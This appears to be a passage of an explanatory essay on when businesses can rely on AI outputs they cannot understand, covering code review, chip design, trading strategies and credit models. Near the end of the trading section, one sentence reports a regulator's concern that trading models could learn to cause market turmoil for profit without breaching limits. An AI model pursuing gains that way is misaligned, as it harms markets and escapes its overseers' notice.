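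A company that wants software with a proof of correctness has the same task. If it asks for a program that sorts a list of customers and requires only that the output be in alphabetical order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the requirement. The company also has to require that every customer in the input appear in the output. It needs to understand what it wants from sorting, but not how the program does it. Understanding what it wants is easy for a list of customers and much harder for a loan approval system.

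### When a check lets some errors through

Most checks are less reliable than Lean's kernel, and an AI system that produces many candidates will find the gaps. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, built a mathematical model of a system that generates results, keeps those that pass a check and learns from them. When repeats within a batch are rare, the numbers it accepts are roughly

new good results = N × r × M

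bad results = N × δ × U

where N is the number of candidates, M is the share that are good and new, and U is the share that are bad. The check passes a good candidate with probability r and a bad one with probability δ (not the δ of the conjecture).

A check that is accurate enough at the start of a search may not be accurate enough later, when new good designs are rarer. Suppose a company generates candidate designs in batches of 10,000, half of each batch is bad, and the check passes every good design and 1% of bad ones. At first, 20% of the candidates are good and new, so the company gets 2,000 new good designs and 50 bad ones. Later, after the system has found most of the easy improvements, only 0.2% are good and new, and most of the other good designs repeat earlier finds. The company now gets 20 new good designs and still 50 bad ones per batch. To make good designs the majority of its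 new finds again, it would have to reduce the check's error rate from 1% to below 0.4%.

### Radio chips that engineers can measure but not read

Radio-frequency chips send and receive the signals in phones, car radar and satellite links. Engineers traditionally design them by hand, starting from familiar circuit layouts. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton instead works backward from the performance the chip needs. *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design* (Karahan, Liu and colleagues, December 2024) describes the group's method. A neural network predicts how a pattern of metal will respond to radio waves, and a search program repeatedly varies the pattern and keeps the versions with the best predicted performance. The group then manufactured several of the designs and measured them.

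The resulting layouts are often counterintuitive but outperform traditional chips, according to Princeton University (2025). "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta said in Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design*. In 2026, he compared one amplifier's layout to a QR code. The method produces a complex structure in minutes, while conventional algorithms may take weeks. Engineers can use it to design for lower energy use or a wider range of frequencies. The group's prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency, according to Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*.

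Another team used a similar method in *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers* (2026) to design a Doherty amplifier, a type built to stay efficient below full power. The team manufactured one with an AI-generated pattern of pixels at its output. Between 1.9 and 2.5 GHz, it turned 51–63% of the supplied power into radio signal at peak output, and 48–54% at a quarter of peak output. The pattern does four jobs at once, including combining power and correcting the signals' timing, which helps explain why an engineer can't point to the part that does any one of them.

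Engineers can adopt such a chip without understanding its layout because the requirements are mostly numbers that an instrument can measure. Futurism reported that the method also produces faulty designs, but a faulty amplifier fails on the test bench before anyone puts it in a phone. If an engineer can't repair a layout, the search can produce another in minutes.

Engineers also know the equations that govern radio waves, so they can simulate a layout at a frequency nobody has measured. This lets them predict much of what they could if they understood the layout, even though they can't say why it has its shape. The lender has no such equations for its borrowers. Even for a chip, measurements of one prototype don't show how a million copies will vary, or how they will perform after ten years in a hot car. The manufacturer has to add both to its requirements and test for them separately.

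### Why Google wanted code it could read

Google must decide which computer in its data centers should run each job. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processor is idle, that half is wasted. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, found a better rule for placing jobs. Its language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the models build on the best ones.

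Google tested the new rule in a simulator on past workloads and then introduced it across its data centers. DeepMind reported that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. In a fleet of a million identical machines, that would equal the capacity of about 7,000 machines.

The engineers also had a candidate from deep reinforcement learning, which would have used a neural network to make the choice. They preferred AlphaEvolve's rule because it performed better, and because people could read it, debug it, predict what it would do and deploy it easily. They therefore gave up no performance for readability, but they still listed it as a separate advantage, even though they could measure performance directly. This makes sense for a scheduler, which affects nearly everything the company runs. Engineers can't test it in a simulator on jobs that haven't been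 submitted yet, and if it fails at night, the engineer on duty needs to find the cause quickly.

AlphaEvolve also sped up one of the calculations used to train Google's Gemini models by 23%, which shortened training time by 1%. The faster program had to produce the same results as the old one, and that requirement was nearly complete. Readability matters less in such a case because engineers can compare the two programs on as many inputs as they like.

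### Software that fewer people review

For most business software, there is no older program that does exactly the right thing to compare the new code against. A test confirms that a particular input gives the expected result, but a company also wants its software to handle inputs nobody thought of, keep out attackers and be easy to change next year. Engineers used to catch some of the problems that tests miss by reading each other's code before accepting it, but AI agents now write code faster than engineers can read it.

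In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It counts pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before merging them into the main program.

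| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

Output rose 2.09-fold, and pull requests also became larger. AI accounts for between about a 1.5-fold increase and the full 2.09-fold, depending on how much of the growth shared by all developers was due to AI. The total number of pull requests tripled while the reviewed share fell, so the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Reviewers worked harder but couldn't keep up, as the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by only about two thirds.

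The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence that less human review did not cause a sudden drop in quality, but it does not rule out a gradual one. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, and their share fell only because other pull requests rose faster. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 2.1-fold for new features, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code.

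Other organizations have also reduced their checking. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code repositories from 224 organizations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those with a trace. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines of AI-assisted code as they had in early 2024, before such tools were in use. For the other pull requests, the figure was 46%, though some of those may have involved AI that left no trace. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people made with AI were closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code presumably knew it less well than core members did, but they got approval faster and with less scrutiny.

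Automated review has replaced some of the missing human review of code, but it is a much weaker check than Lean's kernel is for proofs. The kernel is a small program that follows fixed rules and has nothing in common with the AI system that wrote the proof. An AI reviewer may be as opaque as the AI that wrote the code and may miss the same errors, and it has no complete statement of what the code is for.

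### How much of the extra code gets used

Skipping human review may save less than you would expect from the amount of new code. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier.

| Tools adopted | Increase in commits (saved sets of code changes) |
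|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 40% |
| Autocomplete and interactive agents | 140% |
| Both of these and autonomous agents | 180% |

The number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50%, but the number of software releases rose by only 30%. Comparing 180% with 30% slightly exaggerates the gap. Eastwood points out in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not estimate an effect of autonomous agents on releases, because these agents can't release software themselves. It is fairer to compare the increase in releases with the 140% increase in commits.

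Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by the work that people still do between writing code and releasing it. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, and the two are poor substitutes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight (chosen here for simplicity), the formula for one stage is

output = [½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³]^(−1/3)

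Doubling the code while effort stays the same raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. Such a company gains more from speeding up review and testing than from generating more code. If it uses the waiting rule to decide whether to study a coding agent before adopting it, it should calculate the yearly savings from the software it releases, because using the amount of code would greatly overstate the cost of delay.

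Releases may not be worth much to customers either. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any marketplace. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may not have found them yet.

### Flaws that appear late

Neither study can show how often AI-written code fails after a year or two. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests written by AI rose most steeply after November 2025, and the data end in April 2026, so much of the AI-written code was less than six months old. Reverts also mostly catch mistakes that somebody notices quickly, because once other code depends on a change, engineers are more likely to patch it than to undo it. A security hole that nobody has exploited yet doesn't appear in the data.

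Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. Their data also leave out software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses. Such software often stays in use for many years, so maintenance and failures that appear late may matter most for it.

The time spent on maintenance depends on whether somebody will need to understand the code later. Suppose an engineer would need two hours to read a change carefully now, but eight hours to work it out next year, once the reasons for it are lost. Skipping the reading saves time on average if there is less than a 25% chance that anyone will need to understand the change. The chance is well below that for a report that an employee runs once, but above it for software that calculates customers' bills, because prices and tax rules will change.

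AI can also shorten the later work by explaining old code, much as Astra helped Moshkovitz find her way through the Unique Games paper. If it cuts the eight hours to three, skipping the reading saves time whenever the chance of needing to understand the code later is below 67%. But these figures include only engineers' time. If the company's payment system is down for those eight hours and the company loses $10,000 an hour, it loses $80,000, far more than reading the code in advance would have cost.

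The evidence on these problems is mixed. He et al. cite studies in which AI tools made code more complex, led to more rewriting and weakened developers' understanding of their own programs. They also cite a controlled experiment in which developers found code that other people had written with AI no harder to extend than code written without it. That experiment doesn't show what happens when nobody has read the code.

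### A test for whether checking is enough

A company can rely on checking an output without understanding it if the requirement covers everything the company cares about, the tests match the conditions of use, and any failure would be visible and reversible. In the waiting rule, a complete requirement and realistic tests reduce q, the chance that an output has a serious flaw despite passing its tests. Visible and reversible failures reduce L, the loss from such a flaw. A company can therefore tolerate some doubt about the tests if it can quickly notice and undo a mistake.

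| Output | Is the requirement complete? | Do the tests match use? | Is failure visible and reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof | Yes, if the statement is right | Yes, the proof covers every case | Hardly matters |
| Layout of a company's web page | Mostly | Yes | Yes, staff can restore the old page |
| Program that deletes old customer records | Mostly | Partly | No, unless the company keeps a copy |
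| Lender's network | No, it must also be fair and give reasons | Only while the economy stays similar | No, defaults take months and the loans stand |

The company can check the web page and publish it without anyone reading the code. It can also use the deletion program without anyone reading its code if it keeps a copy of every deleted record for ninety days, as long as somebody would notice a missing record within that time and the law allows the company to keep it. Keeping copies may cost less than having an engineer study the program, and it also protects against mistakes the engineer would miss.

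A successful test on past data, such as a lender's test on old loans or a trading firm's test of a strategy on old prices, meets only some of the requirements for adoption. The lender can limit the damage if its network is wrong by starting with small loans and short terms. It can switch the network off in a day, but it can't take back the mortgages it has already granted.

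## What have trading firms done with strategies they cannot explain?

The best-known case is Man Group, a London investment firm that managed about $96 billion in 2017. That year, Bloomberg's *The Massive Hedge Fund Betting on AI* described how the firm came to rely on a trading system that had alarmed its executives.

Around 2012, engineers at AHL, Man Group's computer-driven trading unit, built a system that looked for profitable patterns by itself. It did very well in simulations, but the engineers couldn't explain its trades. Man Group usually gives a promising idea real money within weeks, but executives ordered more testing for this one. Luke Ellis, who later became chief executive, knew that the system would lose money at some point, as every strategy does, and that big clients would not be satisfied if the firm couldn't tell them why.

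The system stayed in testing until 2014, when Nick Granger, a portfolio manager with a doctorate in mathematical logic, let it trade a small amount of money from a portfolio he ran. It made a profit, so he kept increasing the amount. By 2015 AI was producing roughly half the profits of AHL Dimension, one of the firm's biggest funds, while controlling only a small part of its assets. By 2017 four Man Group funds with a combined $12.3 billion used AI.

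### What the delay cost and what the firm learned

Bloomberg doesn't say how much the delay cost, but its other figures can be used for a rough estimate. Dimension held $5.1 billion in 2017, more than five times as much as at the start of 2014, so it had about $1 billion or less when the quarantine ended. It gained almost 15% in the three years to June 2017, or nearly 5% a year. If AI earned half of that, each year of delay cost the fund's clients up to about $24 million. Hedge funds typically keep a fifth of profits, so the firm may have lost around $5 million a year in fees, plus whatever new clients would have paid. That seems a small amount for a firm of its size to give up to avoid a loss it couldn't explain.

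The delay may have cost more than this, because the waiting rule assumed equal savings every year and the early years may have been the most profitable. *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026) studied American hedge funds from 2005 to 2024. According to NBER's summary of the study, *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026), funds that used AI to choose trades beat other funds by about 0.5 percentage points a month before 2017. After that, the study found no detectable advantage, even among early adopters. At the earlier rate, a firm that waited two years would have missed extra returns equal to about 12% of the money it would have invested.

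In return, Man Group got a track record. "We couldn't break it," Granger told Bloomberg, referring to testing. He said he enjoyed not knowing why the system made certain trades, because it meant the system was finding things he didn't know. Ellis said that if you know exactly what a system is doing and why, it isn't machine learning.

The firm also built safeguards. Engineers capped the system's exposure and trading costs, people examined unusual trades before execution, and an "autopsy" tool helped engineers learn why the system had made certain decisions. In August 2015, for example, the system profited from a fall in share prices and then bought after American markets had dropped about 3%. Granger said it had learned from earlier sell-offs that prices recover. He may be right, but he was explaining a profitable trade after the event. Predicting when the system would start buying would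 have been better evidence that he understood it.

This went well as a pilot. Granger limited the possible loss at each stage and increased the stake only after a profit. But the firm never answered the question that had worried Ellis. It made money, and clients joined without getting an explanation. Cliff Asness, a founder of the investment firm AQR, made a related point after many computer-driven funds did badly in 2018. According to Financial Advisor's *AQR's Asness*, he said that clients rarely ask for explanations in good years, but "in a tough year, you need intuition".

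Man Group's story is also a single success, told mostly by the people behind it. Since 2011, an index of 12 funds that used AI had failed to beat the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, though it did slightly better than hedge funds in general. Joseph Simonian of Natixis Investment Managers said in *Quants ‘running into walls’ with AI interpretability* that outsiders don't hear about failed attempts because firms don't open funds based on them. The same article reports that BlackRock, a much larger investment firm, shelved some neural networks for estimating liquidity risk because they were hard to interpret.

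### Why a good backtest is weak evidence

A backtest calculates how much a strategy would have earned on past prices. Traders usually judge the result by its Sharpe ratio, the average yearly return above that of cash, divided by the volatility of those returns. To see whether luck could explain a result, they can calculate

t = Sharpe ratio × √(number of years)

and look for a value of at least 2. A strategy with a ratio of 0.5 needs 16 years to get there, and one with a ratio of 1, which is very good, needs four. Three years of real trading at a ratio of 1 gives a t of only 1.7, so even Man Group's successful pilot couldn't rule out luck.

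Very fast strategies are easier to judge because they make many small bets. One with a ratio of 4 would reach the threshold in three months. This fits what Asness said in Trusted Insight's *AQR's Asness Says Machine Learning Won't Replace Stock Pickers* (2016). He was still skeptical of machine learning then, but he expected it to dominate in high-frequency trading, where firms have "a ton of data" and can repeat the same experiment again and again.

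The threshold of 2 is also far too low for a strategy that someone picked because it had the best backtest. Suppose a firm tests many unrelated strategies on ten years of prices, and none of them has any real merit. The best one will still look good:

| Worthless strategies tested | Average Sharpe ratio of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 1.03 |
| 10,000 | 1.22 |

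A person who tries ten trading ideas can report all ten, but an AI system may try thousands before anyone sees the best one. Without knowing how many it tried, a firm can't judge how impressive the best result is, and it can't collect more historical data to check. Even a real pattern may disappear once other traders find it.

Language models bring a further problem, because their training data can include information about the period on which they are tested. Texas McCombs' *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a commentary from a finance instructor at the University of Texas, describes tests in which language models seemed to earn returns of up to thousands of percent. When researchers moved the tests to dates after the models' training data ended, the best performers lost half their returns or more, and many earned about nothing. Klement (2026), in *AI cannot pick stocks*, reports that researchers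 at Tsinghua University tried to remove this advantage by hiding the identities of Chinese stocks. Between the start of 2024 and April 2026, one model gained 85.3% while the market index gained 36.9%, and another lost 24.2%. A firm that ran several models and noticed only the winner would make the mistake in the table.

Knowing the reason for a pattern gives a trader evidence from outside the backtest. For example, a trader who knows that a share rises because index funds will soon have to buy it can expect the pattern to end if the funds change how they buy. But having a reason doesn't guarantee that a strategy works. Spitznagel (2026), in *I Let an AI Test My Life's Work*, used AI to test the strategy from his own career as a portfolio manager and found no edge over chance.

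### Do very complex models predict returns better?

Traders have long preferred simple models because complex ones can fit random noise in past prices. In an influential 2020 study of stock returns, Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu challenged this preference by showing that decision trees and neural networks can find interactions between variables that simpler models miss.

In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Malamud, Kelly and Zhou (2024) predicted the monthly return of the American stock market from 15 variables, such as the ratio of dividends to prices. They turned these into up to 12,000 new variables, each the sine or cosine of a random weighted sum of the originals, and fitted a model to as little as twelve months of returns. With 12,000 coefficients and twelve observations, infinitely many models fit perfectly, and the method picks the one with the smallest coefficients.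 The model's predictions for later months produced a profitable trading strategy, and larger models did better, although according to traditional statistics such models should be useless.

Kelly heads machine learning at AQR, which sells strategies that use it. He told Bloomberg that the preference for small models is "a learned bias" (interview excerpted in Climateer Investing's *AQR's "Hard to Believe" Study Spurs Clash*, 2025). By then, at least six papers had challenged the result.

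Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, worked out what the giant model actually does. When a model has many more variables than observations, its forecast is just a weighted average of the returns it was trained on:

forecast = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₁₂r₁₂

Here r₁ is last month's return, r₂ the return of the month before, and so on. Each weight w depends on how closely today's conditions resemble those before that month's return. With thousands of random variables, the resemblance is approximately

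exp(−2d²)

where d is the distance between the original 15 variables at the two dates. At a distance of 0.3 the resemblance is 0.84, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.14. The weights also take account of how much the past months resemble each other.

Most of the 15 variables change slowly, so the most recent months resemble today the most and get the most weight. The calculation with 12,000 variables therefore amounts to a simple rule of betting that the market will keep moving in its recent direction, which traders call momentum. The bets get smaller when the variables jump around, because past months then resemble today less.

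Nagel tested this by altering past returns so that gains tended to be followed by losses. The model kept betting on momentum and lost money, so it had not learned from the data that momentum pays. He also removed most of the useful information from the 15 variables while keeping their slow movement and their shifts in volatility, and the model earned almost as much as before. A simple strategy that gave steadily less weight to older months and bet less in volatile periods captured most of the model's apparent skill.

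This is the kind of understanding that matters to a trading firm, because the firm can use it to predict failure in a market where returns reverse. An ordinary backtest would have missed the danger because momentum was profitable in the years it covered. Nagel found it with algebra and altered data, which cost little compared with a bad year of trading.

Nagel reports that Jonathan Berk also objected to the Sharpe ratios because they were averaged over 1,000 sets of random variables, so no investor could have earned them. Daniel Buncic found that the benefit of complexity vanished when he combined the forecasts from different random sets before measuring performance. In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) replied that the challenges have little bearing on the original theory or findings. On Buncic's point, they argue that combining many simple models effectively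 creates a complex one.

The newest work strengthens the critics' case. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, confirmed that the model's errors shrink as it grows beyond the number of observations. Even so, it never beat a forecast that simply used the average past return. They also showed that the number of variables is a poor measure of complexity, because a penalty on large coefficients can make most variables irrelevant. A better measure is the effective number of parameters,

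1 + Σ d²/(d² + z)

where z is the size of the penalty and each d² measures how much the data vary in one direction. A model with 1,000 variables and an enormous penalty has about one effective parameter, while a model with 15 variables and no penalty has 16. So the bigger model can be the simpler one.

Guo and colleagues prove that if the variables contain no useful information, the best penalty is infinite and the best forecast is the historical average. The proof doesn't establish that the variables are useless, but models trained on them did not significantly outperform models trained on randomly reshuffled versions of the same variables.

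The critics seem right that twelve monthly returns are too few to learn from, but their results do not settle whether complex models help when a firm has data on thousands of stocks. Nagel accepts that a model may learn more from a short history in that case. In a report that Hedder quotes, AQR itself calls the improvements from complex models "real but modest" and gives market-timing Sharpe ratios of about 0.3. At that ratio, a strategy would need about 44 years of trading to reach a t-statistic of 2.

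### Should a trader need a reason?

In April 2026, Martin Lueck told the Financial Times that he would be uncomfortable putting money into a strategy without understanding what drives its returns, according to Hedgeweek. Lueck left AHL, the unit that later built Man Group's system, in the 1990s and then co-founded the hedge fund Aspect Capital. He said he left partly because AHL's trading models were already "black boxes". He uses AI to organize data and test ideas, but wants people to form the hypotheses. He thinks this matters most when markets are under stress and a model's behavior becomes harder to interpret.

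Asness has become the best-known defender of giving machines more control, though he once shared some of Lueck's doubts. AQR had always aimed for an even split between economic intuition and data. In *Cliff Asness on Quant Investing and AI's Role in Finance* (Hopkins, 2025), he admits that his discomfort probably slowed the firm's work on AI "for about a year or two", about as long as Man Group's quarantine. A colleague changed his mind by asking what the AI was adding if a simple intuition could always explain its results.

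A pattern can be hard to find but easy to explain once somebody has found it. Asness of AQR gives an example. Older programs for reading company statements counted the word "increasing" as good news, even in a sentence about increasing embezzlement. A language model handles such sentences much better, and anyone can check its answer by reading the sentence. AQR therefore benefits from an opaque model without accepting an unexplained conclusion.

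The two men's views are also closer than the headlines suggest. In Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, Asness complains that one article left out the word "partially" when it reported him saying that his firm had surrendered to the machines. He argues that traders worried so much about fitting noise that they missed real patterns, and that machine learning balances the two risks better. He still thinks a firm needs some intuition to avoid fitting noise.

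Nobody has shown that unexplained strategies earn more. Chen and colleagues found that AI funds' advantage declined, which suggests that being hard to understand doesn't protect a strategy from competition. But they classified funds by whether they used AI, not by whether the managers could explain their trades, so their results don't settle whether Lueck or Asness is right.

### Asking a manager to explain one trade

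Investors choosing between funds can't inspect the models themselves. *The Question That Reveals Whether a Quant Manager Can Explain*, an August 2026 CFA Institute blog post, proposes that they name one trade from the last quarter and ask the manager why the model made it. In a strong answer, the manager identifies the signals behind the trade and gives an economic reason why they should have led to it. In a standard answer, the manager can name the signals but not the reason. If the manager can only point to good overall returns, the investor has cause for concern, though the model may still be sound.

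A manager can't as easily recite a prepared description when someone else chooses the trade, but a fluent one can invent a convincing reason on the spot, and post-hoc explanations of the model may be wrong too. A single trade may also be a poor guide to a fund with thousands of small positions. In O'Shaughnessy's *Surviving the Meme Stock Bubble (Ep. 298)*, Asness says AQR holds about a thousand stocks and bets against another thousand, and that he often doesn't know whether he owns a particular one.

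The investor could improve the test by asking the manager to predict what the model would have done if the company's profits had been 10% lower, or if the whole market had fallen that week. The manager would answer, then run the model on the altered data. Someone who understands the model should usually be right, and being able to tell a convincing story wouldn't help.

*The AI explainability barrier is lowering* reports that firms take longer to approve opaque models for live trading, which gives them their own reason to want explanations. Daniele Bianchi of Queen Mary University of London says in the article that explanation tools, used together, can shorten the wait, and most such analyses now take minutes. He calls the choice between simple models and effective ones a "false dilemma". That is too optimistic if the explanations don't reflect how the model works, but the analyses are quick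 enough that a firm loses little by running them and checking what the explanations predict.

### How quickly an automated error can grow

On August 1, 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of unintended trading. The cause was a faulty software release, not a model that nobody could explain. A technician had failed to install new code on one of Knight's eight servers. That server still held an old, unused function, and the new release reused the signal that activated it. When the market opened, the function kept sending orders even after earlier ones had been filled.

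Knight made more than four million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It lost an average of about $10 million a minute during the malfunction. Staff didn't know what was wrong, and in one attempted repair they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This activated the old function there too and made the losses worse.

Engineers could have understood every line of this program, but Knight had no automatic control to stop trading once the firm's total exposure passed a limit. A five-minute delay in shutting the program off by hand would have cost Knight about $50 million. An opaque model needs an automatic control even more, because staff are less likely to diagnose a fault in time.

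### When feedback and an off switch are not enough

Trading suits opaque systems better than most businesses do, because a trading firm sees its gains and losses every day. It can also start with a small stake, limit each position in advance and stop sending orders within seconds. If the system simply malfunctions, the firm will probably know before it has lost much.

Daily results are much less informative about whether a working system has any skill. Judging a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, for example, takes 16 years. Like a small pilot, daily results can also miss rare failures. A strategy that earns a little every month by risking one enormous loss will look better than a safer one until the loss occurs.

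A firm that switches off a trading program still holds what the program bought. It has to sell those holdings, and in a crisis its own sales push prices down. During the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when automated trading amplified a sudden fall, Procter & Gamble's shares lost almost 40%, and some other companies' shares briefly traded for a penny.

The danger is greater when many firms hold the same positions. In August 2007, computer-driven stock funds suffered heavy losses within days. Asness thinks many investors had bought these funds with no idea what they did, so when they needed cash, they sold these funds first. As prices fell, other funds holding the same stocks lost money too. AQR cut some of its most volatile positions because it was reaching its risk limits. Asness says most of the losses were recovered over the next two weeks.

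Position limits can make a temporary loss permanent. Suppose a fund falls from $100 million to $80 million and then sells half its holdings. If prices recover fully, it ends with $90 million, while a fund that sold nothing gets back to $100 million. If prices fall by another 25%, the fund that sold has $70 million left and the other has $60 million. The manager needs to know whether the losses come from a strategy that has stopped working or from other people being forced to sell.

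Asness has a rule for some of these cases. If AQR loses money because cheap stocks became even cheaper without any bad news about the companies, he may increase the bet, but if it loses on momentum, he changes the position. To follow such a rule, a manager has to know which kind of bet lost the money. When clients asked why a system like Man Group's had lost money, the daily results would show the size of the loss but not which response was right.

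It is still unclear how closely the returns of AI funds move together. An earlier version of *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (2025), by Chen and colleagues, found that they moved together more than those of other funds. The 2026 version found the opposite, with an average correlation of 0.021 between pairs of AI funds and 0.124 between pairs of other funds. The newer figures are averages over mostly ordinary months, and funds whose returns are usually weakly correlated may still sell the same assets in a panic. AI funds were also small, with about $12 billion in assets in 2024. *The downside of AI for investment analysis* (Klement, 2026) explains that Andrew Lo of MIT and colleagues had to use a simulation to study what would happen if most investors relied on one dominant model.

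The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has raised the possibility that trading models might learn to cause market turmoil because it is profitable. In that case, the firm would see excellent daily results and no breach of its position limits, so nobody there would have any reason to shut the model down.

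## What have lenders done with credit models they cannot explain?

Many American lenders have held back from using complex credit models or adopted them in forms simple enough to explain. Blattner and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, attribute this to doubt about whether lenders could trust such models and still comply with the law.

Lenders have good reason to be more careful than trading firms. A trading program makes or loses money every day, but a loan can take years to go bad. If a lender uses a new model to make 50,000 loans a year and judges each loan after 24 months, it will have made 100,000 loans before it can fully judge the first ones. Missed payments give some warning sooner, though borrowers who can still refinance may not miss any.

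The lender also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, whereas a trader can use published prices to calculate what a rejected strategy would have earned. Credit bureaus' borrowing records may show how a refused applicant handled another lender's loan, but not if every lender refused the applicant.

A lender can pay to fill this gap by approving a random sample of people it would normally refuse. Suppose it makes 1,000 such loans, 15% of the borrowers default, and it loses $3,000 on each default and earns $100 on each of the other loans. The experiment costs $365,000, and the lender has to wait for the loans to run before it learns the default rate among these people to within about two percentage points.

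Lenders face a further difficulty because the law requires them to tell applicants why they were refused, whereas a fund doesn't have to explain why it declined to buy a share.

### How much better the newer models predict

*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) compared machine-learning models with logistic regression, the traditional method, on American mortgages. Logistic regression adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability of default. Machine learning predicted defaults better, but some groups gained more than others. The team reported in VoxEU that a random forest, which averages many decision trees, rated about 65% of White and Asian borrowers as safer than the traditional model did, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers. They concluded that approvals would probably rise in every group, but that average interest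 rates could rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers.

*Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (Zhao and Cochran, 2025), a newer study for FinRegLab, a nonprofit that tests financial technology, compared logistic regression with XGBoost. XGBoost is a common method that adds together many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The data covered accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. Some models used only credit-bureau records, while others also used "cash flow" data from people's bank accounts.

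| Model | Chance of ranking a defaulter as riskier than a non-defaulter | Applicants approved at a 3% risk cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, credit records | 86.5% | 65.2% |
| Logistic regression, credit records and bank accounts | 86.8% | 65.7% |
| XGBoost, credit records | 88.3% | 67.7% |
| XGBoost, credit records and bank accounts | 88.5% | 68.2% |

Changing the method helped more than adding the bank data. At this cutoff, which suits mainstream lenders, the XGBoost models approved nearly 4% more people than the matching logistic regressions, but at least 9% fewer of those who later defaulted. At the looser cutoffs that high-risk lenders use, approvals rose less or fell, but the models avoided a larger share of the defaulters.

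A lender can use these percentages to roughly estimate the cost of delay. Suppose a credit card company receives a million applications a year, 1.5% of its approved customers default, each default costs it $3,000, and each additional customer earns it $100. XGBoost would bring it about 25,000 more customers, worth $2.5 million, and prevent about 880 defaults, saving $2.6 million. The company would give up roughly $5 million by keeping logistic regression for another year.

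But some lenders would gain much less. When Zhao and Cochran replaced the detailed credit records with an ordinary credit score and added the bank data, logistic regression raised approvals by 1.0 percentage point and XGBoost by only 0.4. A small lender that buys a score and has few data scientists might reasonably stay with the simpler method.

The study also gives little evidence of how the models would perform in a recession. Zhao and Cochran followed each account for only 12 months and tested the models on other months from the same stable period. Their sample included few people with little or no credit history. JPMorgan Chase and Capital One, which both lend to consumers, supported the work. The comparison may also overstate how much lenders give up by using a model they can explain, since a carefully built interpretable model might beat an ordinary logistic regression, as Rudin's examples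 suggest.

### Who benefits from the gains

Zhao and Cochran divided people by credit history, by income and by race, and found that the better models predicted more accurately for every group. People with recent problems on their credit records had particularly large and consistent increases in approvals. Among people with low to moderate incomes, the models were especially good at avoiding loans that ended in default. These findings are compatible with the mortgage study, because a person can become more likely to get a loan and still pay a higher rate than before.

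A lender's actual decisions can differ from such simulations. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a large American online lending platform. Loans to men and to Black borrowers earned lower profits than loans to other groups, which suggests that the platform had approved these borrowers more readily than their risk justified. The model excluded race and gender, as the law required, but it was still not equally accurate for everyone. The platform could find such an error by comparing profits across groups, without understanding the model's calculation, but only once the loans had run long enough to show a profit or a loss.

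### Testing the tools that explain a refusal

A lender that uses a complex model needs a post-hoc explanation method to find the reasons for each refusal. Blattner and Spiess worked with FinRegLab to test such methods. The tests on refusals included tools from six companies that sell them, and the researchers added four open-source tools. The tools had to explain several credit models, including a logistic regression, an XGBoost model and a large neural network with hundreds of inputs.

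Each tool had to explain the refusals of the same 3,000 credit card applicants, all of whom the XGBoost model had rated more than 10% likely to default. For each applicant, the tool had to name the four inputs most responsible for the refusal. Most tools used one of two kinds of feature attribution, SHAP or LIME. SHAP averages each input's effect over many combinations of the other inputs. LIME creates data points similar to the applicant, has the model score them, and fits a simple formula to the scores.

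Blattner and Spiess then tested the reasons in two ways. First, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four inputs. If those inputs explained the refusal, the model should refuse that applicant too. Second, they changed the four inputs, mostly for the better, to see whether the model would accept the original applicant. For comparison, they repeated both tests with four inputs picked at random.

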